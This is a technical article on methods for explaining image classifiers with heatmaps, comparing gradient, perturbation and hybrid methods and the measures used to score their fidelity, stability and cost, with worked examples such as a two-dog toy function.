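# Hybrid gradient and perturbation methods for explaining image classifiers, and the trade-off between fidelity, efficiency and stability

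## Gradients, perturbations and the reasons to combine them

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as goldfish, tennis ball or wolf. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic, using numerical settings learned from labelled photographs. A person can inspect this arithmetic, but there is far too much of it to follow, so researchers have looked for ways to summarise it. One common summary is a heatmap, which scores each pixel or region of the image by its importance to the classifier's output.

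Most heatmaps come from one of two families of methods. Gradient methods use calculus to find how fast the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. They are quick and cover every pixel at once, but they describe only tiny changes. Perturbation methods hide or blur part of the image, run the classifier again, and measure how the score changes. They test changes big enough to matter to a person, but they can take thousands of runs. Hybrid methods use both gradients and altered images to produce one heatmap.

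Designing such a method means balancing fidelity (how well the heatmap reflects what the classifier relied on), efficiency (how little computation the method takes) and stability. Stability can mean that the heatmap barely changes when the image barely changes, or that a method with random steps gives similar heatmaps when run twice on the same image.

### The class score and the heatmap

The networks that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied turn a colour image into a list of probabilities, one per class. The last step of the network, the softmax, makes that list out of raw scores called logits. If $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$, its probability is

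$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

"Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability $P_c$, and the choice affects the gradients. The derivative of $P_c$ with respect to its own logit is $P_c(1-P_c)$. This is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, so a very confident classifier has small probability gradients almost everywhere, whatever the image shows. A probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits when they generated artificial images typical of a class.

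A heatmap describes the classifier, and only indirectly the photograph. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. A good heatmap for this classifier would therefore mark the snow rather than the animal. The researchers then showed 27 participants ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing explanations, 10 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

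### Three methods that use gradients

The plain gradient is the simplest. Simonyan and colleagues started from a classifier that just multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. There the size of a weight tells you how important its pixel is. A deep network is nothing like that overall, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a straight-line approximation holds:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

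Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each with its own weight, and the heatmap shows the largest of the three weights, ignoring sign. So a pixel gets a high score if a tiny change in its colour would change the logit a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the weights, 150,528 of them for a 224 × 224 colour image.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the image, so it can miss features that matter. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature may strongly affect the class score overall but have a small derivative at the image in question, because the score has already levelled off. This is usually called saturation. They also found that plain gradient maps look noisy, with high scores on pixels that seem scattered at random.

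Integrated gradients is an answer to saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begin with a baseline image $x'$ that is meant to contain nothing, usually a black one, and move in a straight line from there to the real image $x$. They add up the gradients met along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

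Here $F$ is the class score, which is a probability in the image experiments. The method fades the image in from black and credits each pixel with the part of the change in score that comes from that pixel brightening. The credits always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in score between the real image and the baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral to within 5%, and checking that the credits add up is a quick test of whether the steps were small enough.

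Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, a heatmap therefore cannot highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball. Smilkov and colleagues used this example to argue against any method that multiplies gradients by pixel values.

Grad-CAM takes its gradients further inside the network. The layers of a convolutional network, the type that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, produce feature maps: grids of activations, one grid per channel, each responding to some pattern in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are things like object parts, and give the feature map $A^k$ a weight equal to the average gradient of the logit $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells:

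$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. A region gets a high score if it strongly activates feature maps whose increase would raise the logit. The result is coarse, because in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used it is a 14 × 14 grid, and each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels when the grid is stretched over a 224 × 224 image. Stretching the grid also assumes that a cell depends only on the pixels underneath it, which Zhang and Günther (2026) argue in *FAME* is false in deeper networks.

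### Three methods that hide parts of the image

Sliding occlusion needs no calculus. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. As a heatmap, the score of a region $r$ is the drop it causes,

$$O(r) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r}),$$

where $f$ is the class score and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with $r$ covered. One of their test pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. With the square over the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped a long way and the top label became "tennis ball". With the square almost anywhere else, the label stayed the same.

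RISE hides many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by thousands of random masks, grids of values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (kept), and run the classifier on each result. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is the expected class score given that the mask $M$ keeps that pixel, and they estimate it from $N$ masks:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big] \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

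The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into one notation, interprets the formula in the same way, describing a RISE score as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included, if one ignores the soft edges of the masks.

Those soft edges come from how Petsiuk and colleagues build a mask. They fill a 7 × 7 grid with zeros and ones, each equally likely, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. Masking pixels individually would allow $2^{224\times224}$ different masks, and scattered pixel changes can make a network's output change erratically. In one of their examples, ResNet50, a widely used network, also returned "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the RISE heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

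LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the same kind of experiment. It first cuts the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Then it greys out random sets of patches, runs the classifier on each altered image $z$, and looks for the linear model $g(z') = w\cdot z'$ that best predicts the class scores from the list $z'$ of which patches stayed visible:

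$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The factor $\pi_x$ makes altered images count for less the further they are from the original, with $D$ measuring the distance and $\sigma$ setting how quickly the weight falls off. The term $\Omega$ keeps the model simple by capping the number of patches it may use (ten in the LIME image examples). A patch's weight is how much the class score tends to rise when that patch is visible, according to a linear fit to images near the original. A LIME heatmap cannot be finer than its patches, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that the number of patches depends on both the picture and the algorithm that divides it.

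All three methods have to replace the region they remove, and the replacement can itself be evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of image on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon". Zhang and Günther add that black squares introduce sharp edges that may resemble features of some class, and that blurring a region may not remove its information, because modern networks are robust to blur. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the concern that a class score can also fall because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image. "More direct" is therefore a fair description of perturbation methods, but they measure the effect of replacing a region, and no method can measure the effect of removal alone.

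### An example with two inputs

A function of two numbers is enough to show where the methods part ways. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1+x_2).$$

Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how much of each dog is visible, from 0 to 1. One whole dog is enough for a full "dog" score of 1, and the second adds nothing. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the same behaviour with a small network.

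Both dogs are visible, so $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. If $x_1$ drops to 0.99, the sum is 1.99, which is still above 1, so $f$ does not change. The same is true for $x_2$. Both gradients are therefore zero, and a plain gradient heatmap is blank. Grad-CAM has the same problem if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are activations in two different feature maps, because both weights $\alpha$ are zero.

Occlusion also produces a blank heatmap, because hiding the first dog gives $f(0,1) = 1$ and hiding the second gives $f(1,0) = 1$. Yet hiding both reduces the score to $f(0,0) = 0$. The gradient doesn't capture this drop because it measures only the effect of very small changes, while occlusion hides one dog at a time and the remaining dog is enough to keep the score at 1.

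Integrated gradients from (0, 0) does find it. The straight path runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where $f = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. Both partial derivatives are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 from then on, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1-0)\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha = \tfrac12,$$

and $\mathrm{IG}_2$ is the same. The two halves add up to 1, which is $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, as they must.

That success depends on the baseline. If the path starts from (½, ½) instead, $f$ is already 1 and stays flat up to (1, 1), so both inputs get zero. A blurred baseline image would have the same effect if it still contained enough of the dogs. Attributions that add up to the right total can also divide the credit between inputs in different ways. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging over the two orders of switching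 the inputs on gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who set out this case, call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

RISE and LIME can also detect the redundancy, because some of their random masks hide both dogs. If each dog is independently kept or hidden with probability ½, there are four equally likely masks. $f$ is 1 in both masks that keep the first dog, so RISE gives that dog a score of 1, and the second dog gets the same score. A third input that $f$ ignores, such as a tree, scores ¾, because $f$ is 1 for three of the four combinations of dogs. Only the gap between 1 and ¾ distinguishes the dogs from the tree, and sampling noise can hide it if too few masks are used.

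LIME would give each dog a coefficient of ½ if it weighted the four masks equally and included a constant term. But it gives less weight to images further from the original, and the blank image is the furthest. The more the fit discounts the blank image, the closer both coefficients come to zero. This illustrates Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that the nearby images LIME samples may all lie on the flat part of the function.

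The sure way to catch every such case is to test every combination of visible and hidden regions, which takes four runs for two regions and $2^n$ for $n$ regions. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Fifty superpixels allow about $1.1\times10^{15}$ combinations, which would take about 36,000 years to test at 1,000 images a second. Hiding the superpixels two at a time would take only 1,225 runs and would catch the case with two dogs. Three dogs would require hiding three superpixels at a time, which takes 19,600 runs, and nobody knows in advance how many copies of the evidence an image contains.

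The simplified function above shows only that this failure is possible, but there is some direct evidence from text that real classifiers behave this way. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on product reviews so that they knew which words each one used. On decision trees, a method that removed one word at a time did much worse at finding those words than LIME, which found more than 90% of them. The researchers' explanation is that changing a single feature often has no effect on the prediction. Photographs seem at least as likely to contain duplicate evidence, since an animal has two ears and a coat with the same texture all over, but this is a guess based on the reviews.

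There is also evidence that the methods that need less computation are often good enough. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture of a cat and a dog for which the Grad-CAM heatmap looks very similar to the occlusion map and takes orders of magnitude less computation. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two methods also agree perfectly in the two-dog example, where both maps are blank.

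### What each method costs and needs

The methods also differ in how much access to the network they need. Occlusion, RISE and LIME require only the ability to submit images and read the resulting scores. The gradient methods require the network itself, or at least software that can compute gradients through it, and Grad-CAM also requires the feature maps of a chosen layer.

| Method | Runs of the network for one heatmap | Access needed |
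|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward pass, 1 backward pass | Gradients at the pixels |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Gradients at the pixels |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward pass, part of 1 backward pass | Feature maps and gradients at one layer |
| Sliding occlusion | 441 forward passes | Images in, scores out |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 forward passes | Images in, scores out |
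| LIME | 1,000 forward passes | Images in, scores out |

The counts for the gradient methods come from the papers that introduced them. The other three counts are based on the settings Petsiuk and colleagues used to compare perturbation methods. Their occlusion square was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions if the square stays inside a 224 × 224 image. RISE used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

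RISE, which needs thousands of passes through the model, did better than Grad-CAM in one of the RISE paper's tests. The test deletes pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and tracks how fast the class probability falls. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 and Grad-CAM 0.123, where lower is better. Whether that gap justifies the extra passes depends on the use and on how far one trusts the test. More passes did not guarantee a better score, since sliding occlusion also uses many and scored 0.142, worse than Grad-CAM.

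Recent papers describe a similar trade-off between fidelity and computation. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives. They write that gradients measure local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution, and that gradient-free alternatives may be more faithful but often require more computation. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) argue that perturbation methods often give highly faithful explanations because they probe the model's behaviour directly, but these methods require many forward passes.

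### Four ways to combine them

Gradient and perturbation methods can each offset the other's weakness. One backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel, which could help decide which of the $2^n$ combinations to test. Running the classifier on altered images shows how it behaves far from the original, where the gradient at the original is no guide. Researchers have combined the two in four main ways.

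- Average gradients over perturbed images: SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps.
- Use gradients to optimise a mask: I-GOS, like earlier work by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, adjusts a mask step by step so that hiding a small part of the image lowers the class score as much as possible.
- Use gradients to choose which masks to test: SISE and Group-CAM turn feature maps into masks, as the gradient-free method Score-CAM does, but use gradients to cut down or group the candidates before running them.
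- Use gradients to alter the image: FAME, by Zhang and Günther, changes the pixels themselves in the direction that lowers the class score and takes the size of each pixel's change as its importance.

The boundaries between gradient, perturbation and hybrid methods are a matter of convention. Integrated gradients could count as a hybrid because it computes gradients on faded copies of the image. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, classify both it and SmoothGrad as gradient methods.

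Combining the two approaches does not by itself solve saturation. In the two-dog example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 could be added to each input, which is the middle of the 10% to 20% range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The gradient stays zero unless the noise pulls the sum from 2 to below 1, which happens in roughly one noisy copy in a million, so the average is still practically blank. A mask search that started from the full image and followed the plain gradient would have no direction either. Moving far enough from the original image for the score to change does help, and the hybrids differ a good deal in how far they move.

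Every hybrid method needs gradients, so none of them works on a classifier that its owner offers only as an online service that takes images and returns scores. Explaining such a classifier requires a method that doesn't use gradients, such as occlusion, RISE or LIME.

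## How fidelity, cost and stability are measured

The deletion test that ranked RISE above Grad-CAM is one of many ways to score a heatmap. Scoring is difficult because people usually don't know which pixels a trained network relied on, so they have no correct heatmap to compare with. Most fidelity measures instead change the image, run the classifier again and check whether the class score changes as the heatmap implies. Because these measures also perturb the image, they share the perturbation methods' problem of choosing what to put in place of hidden pixels.

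### Deletion and insertion

To compute the deletion score, Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with a constant value, a few at a time from the highest-ranked down, and run the classifier after each step until every pixel has been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels replaced. A low area is good because it means the probability dropped sharply soon after the top-ranked pixels were replaced. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high area is good for this score.

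Suppose a photograph of a dog divides into four equal regions: head, body, grass and sky. One heatmap ranks them in that order. The probability of "dog" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3 without the head, then to 0.1, 0.05 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the area is

$$0.25\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) = 0.225.$$

A second heatmap ranks the regions in the opposite order, with the sky first. The probabilities are now 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the area is 0.6, so the first heatmap is better.

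If both tests use the same fill for hidden regions, these numbers also give the insertion scores. Revealing the head, then the body, the grass and the sky produces the same images, in reverse, as deleting the sky, then the grass, the body and the head. The first heatmap therefore has an insertion score of 0.6 and the second 0.225. Deletion checks whether the classifier needs the top-ranked regions, and insertion checks whether those regions are enough on their own. The two tests can disagree. In the earlier example with two dogs, hiding one dog leaves the class score at 1, but revealing one dog raises it from 0 to 1.

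The main choice for the user is the fill. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value for deletion, because blurring small patches would hide too little, and blur for insertion, because it avoids misleading sharp edges. They also note that starting from blur raises every method's insertion score, so scores from papers with different fills are not comparable. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), for instance, starts its insertion test from a black image. It argues that deletion is the better test, because its early steps stay close to the real photograph. It also observes that deletion favours sharp heatmaps and insertion favours spread-out ones. The method it proposes does best on deletion and RISE does best on insertion, so its preference for deletion benefits its own method, though the argument about early steps is sound.

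Another choice is how much to hide at each step. *NObSP* (2026) deletes whole regions when it scores class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM), on the grounds that deleting single pixels does not suit such coarse heatmaps.

Heatmaps can also contain negative values, which mark evidence against the class. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scores heatmaps with Quantus, a software library of explanation measures, and keeps the signs for every measure except max-sensitivity. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values throughout. Taking absolute values can change which parts of an image rank highest. If a cat next to a dog lowers the probability of "dog", the cat may rank first, and hiding it first raises that probability.

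Both tests use only the order of the heatmap's values, not their size. The areas also depend on the classifier's initial confidence. If every probability in the dog example were half as large, both areas would halve, although the heatmaps would be no better or worse. In Petsiuk and colleagues' results, all four methods had higher insertion scores on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but also higher (worse) deletion scores. One would expect this pattern if ResNet50 simply gave higher probabilities. The scores are therefore useful for little except comparing heatmaps of the same images on the same network.

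### ROAD: a less visible fill

A constant fill leaves an outline, which can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that tells whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test removes it, but the position of the blank patch still shows which side it was on. This matters most in an older test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the new network learns to use the patch, its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

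Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the fill harder to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\sum_{\text{4 direct}} x + \tfrac1{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x,$$

and adds a little random noise. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the fill is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the equations depend on each other and a computer solves them together.

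ROAD then measures the classifier's accuracy over a whole set of images after removing, say, 10% or 20% of the pixels. The user chooses the percentages and the order. Low accuracy is good if the most relevant pixels are removed first, and high accuracy is good if the least relevant are removed first.

Ideally, both orders would rank explanation methods similarly. Rong and colleagues compared eight methods without retraining on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with the new fill. With the new fill, retraining also made little difference to the rankings (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94), so ROAD skips retraining. ROAD took 33 seconds to score one method, while ROAR took 3,903.

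Information leaked by the outlines of blank patches explains the problems with retraining the network better than the problems without retraining, because a network that never saw blank patches in training has not learned what their shapes mean. Without retraining, the improvement probably comes from altered images that look more like photographs. Agreement between two tests is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that either is right.

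### Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate

Two other measures use the size of the heatmap's values as well as their order. For faithfulness correlation, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, draw random sets $S$ of pixels, all the same size, and replace each set with baseline values. They then correlate the sum of the heatmap values $\phi_i$ in each set with the resulting drop in the class score:

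$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big).$$

A value of 1 is ideal, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means the score fell less when the heatmap implied it should fall more. The correlation is undefined if every set causes the same drop. This happens with the two dogs if each set contains one dog, because the drop is always zero.

The user chooses the baseline, the size of the sets and the number of draws. Nishankar and colleagues hide 224 randomly scattered pixels at a time and make 20 draws per image. Those 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image's 50,176, so hiding them may barely change the classifier's output. With only 20 draws, a heatmap unrelated to the classifier would score between about −0.45 and 0.45 on 95% of images by chance. Averaging over many images reduces this noise, but a single image's score means very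 little at these settings.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the faithfulness estimate in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). They remove features, record the drop in the predicted class's probability, and correlate the drops with the features' relevance scores. A correlation of 1 is ideal. Nishankar and colleagues remove 448 pixels at a time, which covers a whole image in 112 steps, but both the step size and the baseline are choices. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also designed a network that needs no baseline, because setting one coefficient to zero removes a feature.

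### Infidelity, and which heatmap is best for which change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace correlation with an average squared error. Let $x$ be the image, $\Phi$ the heatmap and $I$ a random change that the test subtracts from the image. Then

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

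The term $I^{T}\Phi$ multiplies the change at each pixel by the heatmap value there and adds up the results. This is the drop in score that the heatmap implies, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 would mean that every implied drop matched the actual one.

The user has to choose the distribution of $I$, which could move all or part of the image to a baseline, or use a baseline with added noise. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels loses little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so for photographs they remove squares instead (10 to 30 pixels wide on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs). They rescale each heatmap to fit as well as possible, so that it isn't penalised for using different units, and then average over 1,000 random changes. The results have no common scale across datasets. The gradient multiplied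 by the image scored 2.38 on handwritten digits, 15.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean that it explained the ImageNet network best.

Yeh and colleagues then ask which heatmap has the lowest infidelity for a given kind of change. Two of their propositions correspond to the two families of methods.

Suppose first that $I$ changes a single pixel $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The error is zero when

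$$\Phi_i = \frac{f(x) - f(x - \varepsilon e_i)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to nothing, the right-hand side becomes the partial derivative. For vanishingly small changes to one pixel at a time, then, the optimal heatmap is the gradient.

Suppose that $I$ removes pixel $i$ by setting it to zero. The error is then zero when $x_i\Phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. The left-hand side is the heatmap multiplied by the image at that pixel, and the right-hand side is the pixel's occlusion score. When pixels are removed one at a time, the optimal heatmap multiplied by the image is therefore the occlusion map.

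The optimal heatmap is different for other kinds of change. If the only change takes the whole image to a baseline, any heatmap that implies the right total drop is optimal. This includes integrated gradients, but also heatmaps that divide the same total among the wrong pixels. For one distribution of random masks, the optimum is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each pixel's contribution over every order in which the pixels could be added.

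The general solution is a least-squares fit of the heatmap to the observed score drops, similar in spirit to LIME. It can be written as an average of integrated gradients over the chosen changes, which Yeh and colleagues compare to SmoothGrad, and in this form it combines the two families. It can also be computed without gradients, because integrated gradients enters the formula only through the score drop that it adds up to, and two forward passes give that drop directly.

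The two-dog function $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the infidelity of three heatmaps when both dogs are fully visible, with each heatmap written as (value for the first dog, value for the second).

| Change to the image | (0, 0) | (⅓, ⅓) | (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one dog, chosen at random | 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Hide both dogs | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Any of these three changes, equally likely | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 |

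Each of the three heatmaps is the best in one row. The blank map, which both the gradient and occlusion produce, is perfect if only one dog ever disappears and the worst if both do. No heatmap can reach zero in the last row, because the implied drops for the two dogs add up, and a sum cannot represent the fact that either dog is enough.

Fidelity is relative to a chosen perturbation. A gradient map can be exactly right about the effects of tiny changes to an image, and an occlusion map can be exactly right about the effects of removing parts of it, so any claim that one is more faithful must specify which changes count. Small changes are relevant to someone worried about faint camera noise, while removing the watermark is the relevant test for someone who wants to know whether a classifier depends on it.

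Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make a more general version of this argument. They rewrite eight measures in one notation and find that they differ in which altered inputs they use, what they count as a good response, and how they combine the responses. They also prove that some measures, including infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until its intended use is specified. Rong and colleagues treat disagreement mostly as a bias to remove, although they too say that perfect agreement may not be desirable. The two views are compatible if the causes of disagreement are separated. A fill that reveals the class is a defect whatever is being measured, but changing one pixel and hiding half the image test different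 things.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps with low infidelity are more useful to people. They trained two networks on images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people used heatmaps to judge which half each network relied on. With three ordinary gradient methods, whose infidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, people were right 47% to 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. With the heatmap that minimised infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. But infidelity was defined here using changes that removed exactly one half of the image or the other, which matched the choice people had to make. The result therefore supports using infidelity when the user already knows roughly which changes to test.

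### Localisation

Some measures compare the heatmap with labels that people have drawn on the image. The pointing game reports how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box around the object, and higher is better. Its energy-based version uses the whole heatmap and reports the fraction of its total value that falls on the object. Intersection over union keeps the region of the heatmap above a threshold chosen by the user, then divides the area that this region shares with the object by the area that the two cover together. If the object covers 20 squares of a grid, the region covers 30 and they share 15, the result is 15/35, or about 0.43. A perfect match gives 1.

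The user also chooses between a box and the object's exact outline, which changes the score expected by chance. In Nishankar and colleagues' 1,000 photographs, the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61 in the pointing game. The outlines cover 18%, so an uninformative heatmap scores about 0.18 in the energy-based version. A score of 0.5 is therefore worse than chance on the first measure and nearly three times chance on the second.

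Localisation differs from fidelity, and a high localisation score is a sign of a good explanation only if the classifier relies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A heatmap that correctly marks the road loses points. Similarly, a faithful heatmap for the wolf classifier that relied on snow would do badly on all three measures.

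### Stability when the image changes

Max-sensitivity, also from Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the heatmap among images $y$ within a distance $r$ of the original:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|.$$

A lower score means a more stable explanation. The user chooses the radius, the distance measure, the heatmap scaling and the number of nearby images to try. Yeh and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 0.1 and try 50 random images. They also scale every heatmap to length 1, so a score of 0 means identical heatmaps, about 1.41 means no overlap, and 2, the highest possible score, means exact opposites. Nishankar and colleagues instead scale heatmap values to between 0 and 1, so the upper limit of 2 does not apply to their scores. They try only three nearby images. A random search can only underestimate the largest change in the heatmap, and it does so more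 when it tries fewer images.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had earlier proposed dividing the change in the heatmap by the change in the image. In the two-dog function, the gradient is (1, 1) when the inputs add up to slightly less than 1 and (0, 0) when they add up to slightly more. Any step across that line changes the gradient map by 1.41, so the ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks. Max-sensitivity stays at 1.41, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer it.

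A heatmap that never changes has a perfect max-sensitivity of 0 and explains nothing, so the measure is useful only alongside a measure of fidelity. In Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet results, the heatmap designed to minimise infidelity had the best score on that measure (0.04) but the worst max-sensitivity (1.33) of the methods compared. However, the same paper shows that modest averaging over nearby images can improve both.

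A change in the heatmap may also be correct, because the classifier itself may have reacted to the change in the image. Bhatt and colleagues therefore count only nearby images that get the same prediction. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, measure two properties. Consistency is high if the heatmap stays the same, or moves with the image, when the prediction holds. Sensitivity is high if the heatmap changes when the prediction does, so a high value is good, unlike in max-sensitivity. They alter images in ordinary ways, such as flips, rotations and changes in brightness, and undo any flip or rotation before comparing the heatmaps using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Their final score is the harmonic mean of the two properties. A constant heatmap has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its final score is 0.

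### Repeatability under a new random seed

RISE, LIME and SmoothGrad use random numbers, so they can give different heatmaps for the same image. This variation is separate from max-sensitivity, which measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. Grad-CAM, for example, gives the same heatmap every time it is run on an image, but may give a very different one after a slight change to that image. RISE may give similar heatmaps for similar images, though they can still look speckled because it used too few masks.

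A direct test of repeatability is to run the method several times with different seeds and measure the distance between the heatmaps. For a method that averages over independent random samples, as RISE does, the noise halves when the number of samples quadruples. Published measurements are often less direct. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times with fresh masks, and its deletion score on ResNet50 had a standard deviation of 0.0005, about half a percent of the score. The average over many photographs is therefore repeatable, but individual heatmaps could still differ between runs, and the researchers say that some are noisy. Nishankar and colleagues used one fixed seed, which lets others reproduce their numbers but doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds.

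The two kinds of stability are easy to confuse. If a max-sensitivity test draws new masks for each nearby image, its result includes sampling noise. Running the method twice on the unchanged image shows how much of the result that noise could account for.

### Cost in passes and in seconds

The number of passes is the same on any computer, so it is a fairer way than running time to compare methods from different papers. It is still an incomplete measure, because forward and backward passes take different amounts of time and should be counted separately. A graphics processor can also handle many images at once, so 100 passes may take far less than 100 times as long as one.

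Running time in seconds measures how long a user waits, but it also depends on the hardware, the number of images processed together and the quality of the code. Nishankar and colleagues timed SmoothGrad at 20.9 milliseconds per heatmap and the plain gradient at 31.9, even though SmoothGrad computes several plain gradients for each heatmap. The paper does not explain the difference, but one possibility is that the measurement for whichever method ran first included start-up time. Small differences in running time are therefore weak evidence about the methods themselves.

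Evaluation also takes computation, and measuring stability takes the most because each nearby image needs a new heatmap. With 8,000 masks per heatmap, testing RISE on one photograph and 50 nearby images takes 408,000 forward passes. With three nearby images it takes 32,000, and Nishankar and colleagues chose their small samples to keep the computationally demanding perturbation methods manageable.

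## SmoothGrad and other averages of gradients over noisy images

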